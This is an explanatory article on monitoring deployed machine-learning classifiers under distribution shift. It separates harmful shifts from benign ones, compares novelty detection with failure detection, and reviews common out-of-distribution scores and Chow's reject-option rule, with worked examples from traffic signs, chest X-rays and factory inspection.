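# Telling harmful distribution shift from harmless shift in deployed anomaly detection

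## What makes a distribution shift harmful

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. Almost every deployed model encounters it, for example when a camera ages, the seasons change, or a hospital buys a new scanner. Some of these changes ruin the model's predictions, but many leave them just as accurate. An operator who gets an alarm for every change will soon ignore them all, so the practical task is to build an alarm that responds almost only to the harmful ones.

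Engineers train a model, freeze its parameters and deploy it. Let P be the distribution behind the training data and Q the distribution behind the inputs in deployment. Inputs drawn from P are in-distribution (ID), and inputs drawn from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). A monitor runs beside the model and reduces the model's inputs, internal features or outputs to a number, the score. If the score crosses a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and a person or a fallback system can step in. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) traces such monitors to the engineering of fault-tolerant systems. Its test case is a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft, where the monitor has to reject a wrong location before the rest of the system acts on it.

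Researchers usually sort shifts by what changes. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different or arrive in different proportions, but each has the same correct label it would have had before, as when fog covers the same runway. In a semantic shift, some inputs belong to none of the classes the model knows. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) observe in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the field mostly uses covariate shift to test whether models generalise, and semantic shift to test whether detectors reject what they should. This division suits benchmarks, but it doesn't establish which covariate shifts do damage.

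### Harm depends on the model

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that alarms should separate harmful shifts from benign ones. They call a shift harmful when the model's error after the shift (under Q) exceeds its error before it (under P) by more than a tolerance the user sets in advance, and benign otherwise. The tolerance can be absolute, such as a ten-point drop in accuracy, or relative to the error under P. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses essentially the same definition and compares against the error under nominal conditions.

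In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's illustrations, the data form two round clouds of points, one per class, with centres four standard deviations apart. The share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. This large shift doesn't change the error of a classifier that draws its boundary halfway between the clouds, because it gets about 2.3% of each class wrong, whatever the mixture of the two.

The general rule is short. Suppose that labels depend on inputs as they did in training, and let M be the set of inputs the model gets wrong. The error rate in training conditions is P(M), the probability that an input from P lands in M. In deployment it is Q(M). The change in error is therefore

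Q(M) − P(M)

and nothing else about the shift matters to it. Probability can move around outside M, or around inside M, without changing the error at all.

The table describes an invented traffic-sign classifier that receives four groups of images. It shows the classifier's error rate on each group and each group's share of the images under three distributions. The mix of images within each group is the same in all three.

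| | Sunny | Overcast | Rain | Night | Total variation from P | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate in the group | 2% | 2% | 10% | 40% | | |
| Share in training (P) | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 0 | 5.1% |
| Share in a cloudy season | 10% | 70% | 15% | 5% | 0.5 | 5.1% |
| Share when nights lengthen | 50% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 0.1 | 8.9% |

Total variation, a standard measure of the size of a shift, is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. Here it equals half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares. The cloudy season has a total variation of 0.5 but leaves the error at 5.1%, because the model is as accurate on overcast images as on sunny ones. The longer nights have a total variation of only 0.1, but the error rises by 3.8 points because that probability moves into the group where the model is least accurate.

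The error still cannot change by more than the total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any set, including M. In *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*, Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020) call this kind of bound over-pessimistic because it ignores where the errors lie. In the example, the bound allows an error as high as 55.1% for the cloudy season, but the error would have reached only 24.1% even if all the displaced probability had gone from sunny images to night images.

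Whether a shift is harmful depends on the model and on how much added error is tolerable. The cloudy season was harmless to the original model, but a classifier with the same error rates except for 12% on overcast images goes from 7.1% error overall to 12.1%. The longer nights are harmful to the original model with a tolerance of two points but benign with a tolerance of five. Even precise measurements of the two input distributions are therefore not enough to determine whether a shift is harmful.

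The same calculation applies to semantic shift. If 4% of the images show a type of sign that the classifier has no class for, it misclassifies all of them. These inputs all belong to M and had zero probability under P, so the error rises from 5.1% to 8.9%, as it did with the longer nights.

The identity fails when the relation between inputs and labels changes. Suppose a road authority gives a new meaning to a sign that appears in 5% of images and that the classifier has always read correctly. The error rises to 10.1% because M now includes the images with that sign. The images themselves haven't changed, so the total variation between the input distributions is zero, and so is Q(M) − P(M) computed with the old M.

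A fuller accounting needs a second term. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write Z₀(x) for the model's average loss on input x under the old relation between inputs and labels, and Z₁(x) for its average loss under the new one. With E for an average over the distribution in the subscript, the change in average loss is

(E_Q[Z₀] − E_P[Z₀]) + E_Q[Z₁ − Z₀].

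The bracketed difference is the covariate part, which reduces to Q(M) − P(M) when the loss counts errors. The remaining term is the outcome part, which is five points for the redefined sign. The covariate part can be hard to estimate because Q may produce inputs that P never did, and nobody has measured Z₀ for those inputs. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) handles this by using an intermediate distribution of inputs common to both. It first compares the old losses under P with those under the common distribution, then the old losses with the new ones on the common inputs, and finally the new losses under the common distribution with those under Q.

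An overall error rate can also hide harm to a subgroup. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital readmission model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point gap may not matter clinically, but accuracy could fall much further for some subgroup of patients. They propose that a domain expert set both a minimum subgroup size and the tolerance, so that the test ignores negligible changes that would otherwise cause alarm fatigue.

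### Large shifts that did no damage

Harmless shifts are easy to find in real datasets. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) used COIL-100, a collection of photographs of a hundred objects from many angles. They trained a classifier on angles from 0° to 175° and tested it on angles from 180° to 355°. Their statistical tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They also found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The evidence for this shift was very strong (a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion), but the shift was also harmless.

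The size of a distribution shift does not by itself determine whether the shift is harmful. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) examines a tumour classifier, built on a model that handles both images and text, at two sites outside the one it served. The inputs at both sites differed strongly from its usual inputs, but performance fell substantially at only one. Two sites are too few to estimate how often a large shift is benign.

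Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that correct labels are often absent or late, so practitioners track shifts in the input data instead and learn little about the effect on the model. Determining what can still be inferred without labels is a separate, difficult problem.

Even with labels, a measured loss of accuracy may be sampling noise. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark shift as harmful only if the loss exceeds what such noise could produce, using Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one. With 1,000 labelled images, the margin is about four points at 95% confidence, so the 3.8-point rise from the longer nights falls within it. The bound is loose when errors are rare, and tighter bounds would detect the rise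 from the same sample.

### One input, a batch or a stream

Harm in this sense is a property of a distribution, so a single image cannot be a harmful shift, even if the model's prediction for it is wrong. Monitors therefore differ in what they judge. Rabanser and colleagues class the problem as anomaly detection for a single input, two-sample testing for a batch, and change-point detection for a stream that changes abruptly. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. For streams whose distribution keeps drifting, Podkopaev and Ramdas track the running risk, which is the model's average error over the inputs so far.

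A monitor for single inputs could flag every night image, but 60% of its alarms would be for images that the classifier reads correctly. A batch monitor could detect that night images have tripled, but not which predictions to distrust. It also needs enough data. In the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues, the best method detected large shifts about half the time with 20 samples, but needed 10,000 samples to detect small shifts at the same rate. Small shifts can be the harmful ones, as the example of longer nights shows.

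### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Four basic scores for single inputs recur throughout the literature, and all of them work without retraining the classifier. For an input x, the classifier computes an internal representation z, its features, and from z one number per class, the logits fᵢ(x). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In the versions below, a higher score means a more familiar input or a more confident prediction, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score falls below the threshold.

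- Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the top class, maxᵢ pᵢ(x). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, for catching both wrong predictions and foreign inputs.
- The energy score is log Σᵢ exp fᵢ(x), from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. Strictly it is the negative of the energy.
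- The Mahalanobis score is −minᵢ (z − μᵢ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the average feature vector of class i in training and V is a covariance matrix that all classes share. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It measures the distance to the nearest class centre, adjusted for how widely the features spread in each direction.
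- The k-nearest-neighbour score is −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, the negative distance to the k-th closest training example after scaling all feature vectors to length one. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used k = 50 for one small image dataset and 200 for another.

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores measure distance in feature space, while maximum softmax probability (MSP) and energy use only the logits. MSP can be high even for meaningless inputs; Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average confidence of 91%. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level, which energy keeps. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an in-distribution photograph and an out-of-distribution image have MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

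A threshold fixes two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of cases deserving an alarm that trigger one, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other cases that trigger one. Moving the threshold trades one rate against the other. AUROC, the area under the curve that this trade-off traces, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not account for how rare positives are. If one input in a hundred deserves an alarm, a monitor with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% still produces about five false alarms for each true one.

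Published false-positive rates are easy to misread because many papers on OOD detection treat in-distribution (ID) inputs as the positive class. They set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, which fixes the operator's false-alarm rate at 5% on such data, and report the foreign inputs that also pass as "false positives". By that measure, Liu and colleagues found that 51% of foreign images passed MSP and 33% passed energy, averaged over six test sets.

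No basic score performs best in every setting. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, compared them on five combinations of network and dataset. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.82 on one convolutional network but 0.45, worse than guessing, on a transformer. Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.88. MSP and energy were steadier, between 0.74 and 0.85, but not especially good. These figures measure how well a score separates foreign inputs from familiar ones, and Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, dispute that this is what a monitor should do.

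### Two systems that go by the name of detector

"Detector" can refer to two kinds of system, and harm means something different for each. One is a monitor that warns of a classifier's errors, which make up M. If a new lamp changes every image but the classifier's predictions remain sound, the shift is benign and an alarm about it is a nuisance.

The other is a stand-alone anomaly detector, such as a camera system that looks for defects on a production line. It learns what normal parts look like and flags parts that differ, with no classifier behind it. Yang and colleagues note in their survey that such a detector treats all normal data as one whole, and they name MVTec AD, a collection of images for industrial inspection, as the most popular benchmark. The detector is itself the model here, and its M contains the defective parts it passes and the good parts it flags. Suppose it flags 1%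 of good parts, then 20% after a change of lamp. On a line that makes 1,000 good parts a day, inspectors now pull 200 of them instead of 10. These false alarms are themselves the failure, because there is no second model that could still be giving correct answers.

Inspection is also harder in one respect, because a scratch and a new lamp both change the surface appearance of an otherwise unchanged object. A detector sensitive enough to find faint scratches may well react to the lamp too.

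## Deciding whether an alarm should report novelty or likely failure

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed maximum softmax probability (MSP) for two overlapping tasks, detecting foreign inputs and detecting wrong predictions. Novelty detection flags inputs unlike the training data, whether or not the model handles them correctly, while failure detection flags inputs on which the model's prediction is likely to be wrong. Anyone who builds a monitor has to choose between them, because the choice determines which alarms count as false and therefore which score looks best.

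### The model's scope and the training distribution

Guérin and colleagues make the case for failure. They start from what they call the model's scope, the set of inputs it gets right. If f(x) is the prediction for input x and Ω(x) is the correct label, the scope is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

which is everything outside the error set M. The in-distribution domain is a different set. It contains the inputs that come from the training distribution, and it is the same for every model trained on that data. The scope changes as soon as someone retrains the network or swaps its architecture. An ideal failure detector rejects whatever lies outside the scope, and an ideal novelty detector rejects whatever lies outside the domain.

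| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input is in-distribution | Neither detector alarms | Only the failure detector alarms |
| Input is out-of-distribution | Only the novelty detector alarms | Both detectors alarm |

A novelty detector and a failure detector disagree in two cases. When the model predicts correctly on an unfamiliar input, a novelty alarm causes the system to discard a good prediction, which makes it less available. When the model errs on a familiar input, a novelty detector misses the error, which is a safety problem. If all unfamiliar inputs belong to classes the model has never seen, the first case cannot arise because the model has no correct answer to give, but the model can still err on familiar inputs.

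In practice, engineers build novelty monitors and failure monitors in much the same way. They fit a model of normal inputs to the training data and reject inputs that don't match it. Guérin and colleagues therefore treat novelty and failure as two criteria for evaluating a monitor. The same Mahalanobis score can do well on one criterion and badly on the other.

The choice between novelty and likely failure still has some effect on how a monitor is fitted. In experiments by Guérin and colleagues, a ResNet-34 image classifier misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. A novelty detector should treat these images as normal because they are training data, but a failure detector has no reason to accept them. When the researchers removed such images before fitting a simple monitor that draws boxes around the training features, it caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, with almost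 no loss of precision. The gain is small but consistent, and removing the images takes almost no extra work.

### Where the training distribution ends

Failure is easier to define than novelty, because a prediction can be checked against the correct label once that label is known. Guérin and colleagues brightened test photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and measured a classifier's accuracy at each step. Accuracy fell from 0.937 on the original images to 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379 at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. These results don't show where the images stop being in-distribution. At factor 2 the images differ visibly from the training data, yet the model still classifies about four in five correctly. At factor 4 some images are so washed out that a person might hesitate to give them their original label.

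Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty with medical and industrial images in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They define "out-of-distribution" separately for each test because, they argue, anyone who could draw an absolute boundary in advance would already have a perfect detector.

Researchers treat covariate shift in different ways. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes some studies that count every covariate-shifted image as in-distribution, to encourage robust classifiers, and others that count every one as out-of-distribution. Averly and Chao later sorted the images by whether the model's prediction is correct, which amounts to failure detection.

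Guérin and colleagues offer one unambiguous definition, in which a set of images is out-of-distribution when the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user has fixed. This definition depends on the model and applies only to sets, so it is close to what the previous section called a harmful shift.

### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

Novelty and likely failure are different targets in principle, and Guérin and colleagues tested how much they differ in practice. They paired each of three in-distribution image datasets with nine out-of-distribution ones: three with new classes, three with covariate shifts (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a model fail. Testing these 27 pairings with two network architectures gave 54 scenarios. Since they knew which images were out-of-distribution, they could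 simulate a perfect novelty detector, which rejected all of those images and no others, and count how many of the classifier's errors it caught.

The perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in the median new-class scenario. It did worse on covariate shifts and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected a large share of correct predictions.

The 7% depends on how many foreign images the test contains, and in deployment the figure could be far higher. Suppose a share n of all inputs belongs to new classes and the model's error rate on the rest is e. A perfect novelty detector then catches

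n / (n + (1 − n)e)

of all errors. With equal numbers of new and familiar images and an e of 7.5%, the result is 93%. The traffic-sign classifier of the previous section had an error rate of 5.1%, and 4% of its images showed an unknown type of sign. A perfect detector of unknown signs would catch only 45% of its errors. If unknown signs made up 1% of images, it would catch 17%. The rarer the novelty, the larger the share of errors that comes from familiar inputs.

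The brightness figures allow a similar calculation for covariate shift. If half the images are untouched, half are brightened by a factor of 2, and the detector flags every brightened one, four in five of its alarms fall on correct predictions, and it still misses about a quarter of the errors. At factor 4, it catches 91% of the errors, and 62% of its alarms fall on wrong predictions. Novelty is therefore a decent proxy for failure only when the model does very badly on the new inputs.

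Real detectors have the same weakness. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detection algorithms on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes, and on altered versions of those photographs. All seven rejected significantly more correctly classified images under the covariate shift that the alterations introduced. The scores for these images overlapped with those for images of new classes, so no threshold could reject most images of new classes while keeping the correctly classified ones.

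Grading monitors by novelty can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong one. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios. The box-drawing monitor was clearly the most cautious of the six when the task was to catch errors, but this difference did not appear in the novelty results.

### Scores that do not measure novelty either

These experiments assume that a good novelty detector is possible. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) doubt that one can be built from an ordinary classifier. Neither distance in feature space nor an uncertainty score such as MSP gives the probability that an input came from another distribution. The uncertainty score reflects how unsure the classifier is between the labels it was trained on.

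Li and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses a network trained to classify airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. The network had never needed features that separate cats from dogs, only ones that separate cats from airplanes and trucks, so the dogs landed almost exactly on top of the cats in feature space. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Every dog is both novel and misclassified, so the score failed to detect either novelty or error. Uncertainty can fail in the same way. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

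Both examples are deliberately tiny. For larger models, Li and colleagues devised an oracle test. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and gathered features from ImageNet images and from three foreign datasets. They then trained a linear classifier on these features to tell ImageNet images from foreign ones. No real detector has this advantage, since the foreign data are unknown in advance. They argue that no feature-based method can remove the errors the oracle still makes. The oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet from the hardest foreign set, which contains classes absent from ImageNet but similar to it. Even for a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect 1. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible. That is a little strong, because a non-linear oracle might find a separation that a linear one misses,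 but real detectors do not come close even to the linear oracle.

Much of the gap comes from features that are irrelevant to the particular novelty. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis score to the most informative directions in feature space, its AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one out-of-distribution dataset made detection worse on others, so an engineer cannot choose them without knowing what kind of novel data will arrive.

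The same paper shows this with a one-dimensional example that involves no neural network. The training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the novel data follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. An exact model of the training data scores inputs by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.855. A detector that scores larger values as more novel reaches 0.921, even though it corresponds to a very poor model of the training data, one whose mean is infinitely far below 0. It does better because the novel data happen to lie to the right of the training data, which cannot be inferred from the training data alone.

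Uncertainty scores can be high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a model can be uncertain about the label even when the image is familiar. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models and three unfamiliar datasets, a threshold on maximum softmax probability (MSP) that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

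This part of their critique applies only to novelty detection. Uncertainty about a label is a reasonable sign that the label may be wrong, so a score that fails to detect novelty may still be useful for predicting failure.

### When training for novelty causes failures

Outlier exposure, a popular remedy, also trains the classifier on images from outside its classes and penalizes it unless it spreads its probability for those images evenly over all the labels. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure and another without it. Outlier exposure improved detection of new classes on most of their test sets, but it lowered accuracy on familiar images. Under covariate shift, accuracy fell by over 10%.

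This is probably because the network learned to give low-confidence predictions for many unfamiliar-looking images, including some it could have classified correctly. A covariate shift that was benign for the ordinary model may therefore be harmful for the one trained with outlier exposure. Li and colleagues conclude that developers must decide whether a model should cope with a changed scanner or camera, or report it. Network designers try to make predictions insensitive to such changes, which makes the changes harder to detect by monitoring those predictions.

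Guérin and colleagues would give up novelty as the goal and grade monitors on how well they catch errors. Li and colleagues start from similar evidence but would keep novelty as a legitimate goal and look for methods that estimate it directly.

### A good novelty detector that cannot find errors

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of the gap between detecting novelty and detecting likely failure. It tests 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. One detector, GRAM, scores an input using statistics of the network's activations from its shallow to its deep layers. It separated foreign images from familiar ones with an AUROC of about 90%, whether the network had classified the familiar images correctly (89.67%) or incorrectly (89.66%). But when the task was to tell correct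 from incorrect predictions on familiar images, GRAM's AUROC was 50.03%, about the same as guessing (50%), while MSP's was 84.75%.

Krumpl and colleagues count it as a strength that GRAM's score does not track errors. This does help in detecting novelty, because the score responds to the change in distribution and not to how hard the image is. But as a failure alarm on familiar images, GRAM would be no better than picking images at random. Their test leaves out errors on shifted images, where a novelty score can catch some failures because errors tend to concentrate there. Still, *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several recent studies in which methods tuned for out-of-distribution detection generally did worse at failure detection.

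Simple geometry explains how a score can be so good at one task and useless at the other. A classifier's last layer usually computes the logits from the feature vector h as Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a constant vector. If a shift adds a vector δ to the features and Wδ = 0, then

W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b,

and no prediction changes. Such directions are plentiful, because networks have many more features than outputs. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed shifts of this kind for two chest X-ray classifiers with 1,024 features and 18 outputs. In each classifier, 1,013 independent directions had no effect on any output. A monitor that watched the features raised an alarm for all six constructed shifts, and one that watched the logits raised none.

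Ordinary image changes showed a milder version of the same pattern. Across 30 settings of changes such as blur, noise and contrast, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit monitor in 52%. Typically, about 87% of the change in the features (measured by squared length) lay in directions that could not affect the five logits under study. The percentages may not carry over to a hospital, because they come from artificial distortions applied to two fairly weak classifiers, but the algebra applies to any network with a linear last layer.

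### The case for reporting novelty

Novelty alarms are still useful when new classes can appear. The model cannot classify an input from a new class correctly, so every such input is both novel and a failure. An alarm about an unknown traffic sign is therefore never a false alarm in Guérin's sense. As the dogs show, the model's confidence may stay high on such inputs, so a system likely to encounter new classes needs a way to detect them that doesn't rely on low confidence.

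Novelty is also easier to check in use than failure. An operator can confirm from the file that an X-ray came from a new scanner, but confirming that the classifier misread it requires the correct diagnosis, which may take weeks or never arrive. Guérin and colleagues answer that researchers can easily count errors on the labelled datasets they already have. That works for comparing monitors in a laboratory, and their monitors don't need examples of errors for fitting either. But it doesn't help an operator whose inputs are now unlike anything in the labelled data.

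A correct answer in unfamiliar conditions may also be luck. Accuracy on the brightest CIFAR-10 images was 37.9%. If, as a rough model, the classifier either recognises an image or guesses evenly among the ten classes, it recognises 31% of the images and guesses another 6.9% correctly, so nearly a fifth of its correct answers are lucky. With only two classes and 60% accuracy, two thirds would be. Counting these lucky answers as losses when the monitor rejects them overstates how much useful output it has discarded. This objection matters for a monitor that tries to reproduce the exact pattern of right and wrong answers, but much less for one that estimates the chance of error, since a lucky guess has a high chance of error too.

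Some researchers want covariate shift itself flagged. Yang and colleagues note that a minority argue for rejecting covariate-shifted inputs as well as new classes, because accuracy usually drops on the shifted inputs. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, say it is important to detect every such shift, since a change of style or a corrupted image can also have unpredictable results. Anthony and colleagues treat photographs of skin lesions with ink marks on them as inputs to catch. The marks lower the classifier's performance, and the patient's record doesn't reveal them, so only a monitor that analyzes the image could find them.

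These arguments all depend on a link between covariate shift and error. An alarm about the shift is a nuisance if that link is weak, and if it is strong, as with the ink, a failure detector that worked well would raise the alarm too. The case for flagging the shift is therefore strongest when nobody has measured the model's accuracy under the new conditions and a failure score might be wrong about them.

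Engineers in aviation and road safety define an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as weather, location and time of day. Outside it they have no evidence that the system is safe, even if it happens to perform well. Dario and colleagues, including three of the four people who wrote the earlier paper against novelty detection, now recommend three complementary monitors. One checks the operating conditions, another looks for inputs unlike the training data within those conditions, and the last looks for signs of a wrong prediction. They still regard novelty as at best a rough guide to errors, but they no longer propose that one monitor replace the others.

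### A pandemic that left the accuracy figures unchanged

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for monitoring inputs. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario, and a classifier that checked each image for 14 findings. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, it brought a pattern of lung damage that had been uncommon before, and patients with other complaints stayed away. Radiologists could see both changes clearly.

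The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed during the first wave of COVID-19. Kore and colleagues also ran a statistical test that needed no labels and compared recent X-rays with earlier ones, using both a compressed version of each image and the classifier's outputs. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each after a delay. They conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect changes in the data.

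That conclusion is sound, but the experiment does not show that the real change performance tracking missed was harmful. The pandemic was a benign shift for this classifier by the definition of harm used here, with average AUROC in place of the error rate, so a failure alarm should not have fired.

The 14 labels, however, predate COVID-19 and include no category for it. The classifier could keep detecting fluid and enlarged hearts as well as before while the hospital filled with COVID-19 patients, and no score computed from those labels could show that a category was missing. Failure is measured against a stated task, and novelty can be a sign that the task needs revising.

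The average also hid some detail, because when Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the aggregate measures moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings were more sensitive.

Kore and colleagues also describe situations in which measured performance is unreliable. In one, a hospital estimates accuracy from a fixed monthly sample. With rounder numbers than theirs, suppose the model errs on 8% of men and 20% of women, and the sample contains 90 men and 10 women because that was once the patient mix. The estimated error is 9.2%. If the patient mix reverses, the true error rises to 18.8%, but the estimate stays at 9.2%. In another situation, software extracts the correct labels from doctors' notes, and the same shift that affects the model may corrupt those labels. An alarm about the inputs gives the hospital a reason to redraw the sample or recheck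 the labels. Kore and colleagues accept that drift detection isn't needed for safety when labels are timely and perfect, though it may help to explain a change.

Novelty detection is also not very sensitive in this setting. With samples of 500 X-rays, the test Kore and colleagues used did not detect an artificial increase in male patients of any size they tried. With 4,000, it detected the increase only when it reached 40%. A large hospital might take days to collect 4,000 images, and a small one might take months. Sensitivity also varied between age groups. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the test, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30%, and Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference.

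### Choosing by what the recipient can do

Both targets are legitimate, so the choice should depend on who gets the alarm and what that person can do about it. Somebody who can check or replace a single prediction needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. If p is that likelihood, L the loss that a check would avert and c the cost of checking, then checking pays when

pL > c.

Novelty matters to this person only as evidence about p. Someone who cannot change the prediction but can repair a camera, order new labels or withdraw the model needs to know that conditions have changed, even if every prediction so far has been correct.

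An alarm should report likely failure to people who can act on the prediction, and novelty to people who can act on the system or its data. Badea and colleagues similarly argue that an alarm based on the features alone justifies checking the equipment, the preprocessing and the source of the images. They require further evidence that the predictions have become worse before human review of cases, recalibration or a return to an earlier model.

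**A triage classifier.** Suppose a model sorts chest X-rays into urgent and routine, and a radiologist on duty can read any image immediately. The alarm should then report likely failure. If misfiling an urgent case is as bad as 50 extra readings, an image is worth reading when the chance of error exceeds 2%. If the model is right 99% of the time on images from a new scanner, those images should not trigger the alarm. The radiologist can't do anything about the scanner, so a separate novelty report on batches of images should go to the team that maintains the model, which can respond to a new scanner or a new disease. Given the experience in Mississauga, steady accuracy figures would be a poor reason to omit that report.

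When a camera inspects parts in a factory, the anomaly detector is usually the model itself, and an inspector on the line can pull a part and look at it. The inspector needs an alarm that means "this part is probably defective", not just "this image is unusual". After a change of lamp, every image is unusual, and pulling good parts doesn't fix the lamp. A maintenance technician can fix it, so a change that affects many parts in a row should trigger a novelty alarm for the technician.

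The answer changes if the factory uses a classifier that names defects. Anthony and colleagues trained one on metal nuts that were sound, bent, flipped or scratched, then tested it on nuts with ink on them. No available label fits an inked nut, so any label the classifier gives it will be wrong, and an alarm for novelty is also an alarm for failure. The alarm should go to the inspector, who can set the nut aside.

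Novelty is the natural thing for an alarm to report in a data-collection pipeline. A fleet of cars or a network of wildlife cameras may record far more images than anyone can label, so the monitor picks which ones to send to annotators. Nobody acts on the model's original predictions, and a false alarm leads only to one unnecessary label. An image from unfamiliar conditions is worth having even if the model read it correctly, because it documents those conditions and lets the developers measure accuracy in them.

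A novelty score alone misses familiar images that the model gets wrong, and these are often the most useful for retraining. Part of the labelling budget should therefore go to images with high failure scores. The novelty score should not rely only on the deployed classifier's features, or the pipeline will miss new objects that those features don't separate from familiar ones, such as dogs that look like cats. Li and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on many more classes generally detect new ones better, so a large general-purpose network is a more sensible source of features, even if it is too slow to run in the car.

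## Scoring a single prediction for likely failure

To report likely failure, a monitor needs a score that tracks the chance that a prediction is wrong. The simplest use is selective classification, in which the classifier returns a prediction only when its confidence is above a threshold.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline. Let an error cost 1 and an abstention cost c, and let p be the true probability of the top class for a given input. Answering costs 1 − p on average and declining costs c, so the classifier should answer only if

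p > 1 − c.

This is the earlier test of whether a check is worthwhile, pL > c, with L = 1 and the chance of failure written as 1 − p, because p is now the chance of being right. The rule does not need an exact value of p. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c = 0.2, p = 0.88 and p = 0.96 lead to the same decision, since both exceed 0.8. If c is 0.5 or more, a two-class classifier should never decline, because its top class always has at least a 0.5 chance of being right.

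The two costs can be hard to express in the same units, as when a misread X-ray harms a patient and an abstention takes up a radiologist's time. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, study two formulations that don't require c. The operator can either cap the selective risk, which is the error rate among the answers, and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. They prove that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's. The classifier answers when the chance of error is below some threshold and declines when it is above, and only the position of the threshold differs. (Inputs exactly on the threshold may need a weighted coin toss.) The result holds for any fixed classifier, whatever its accuracy.

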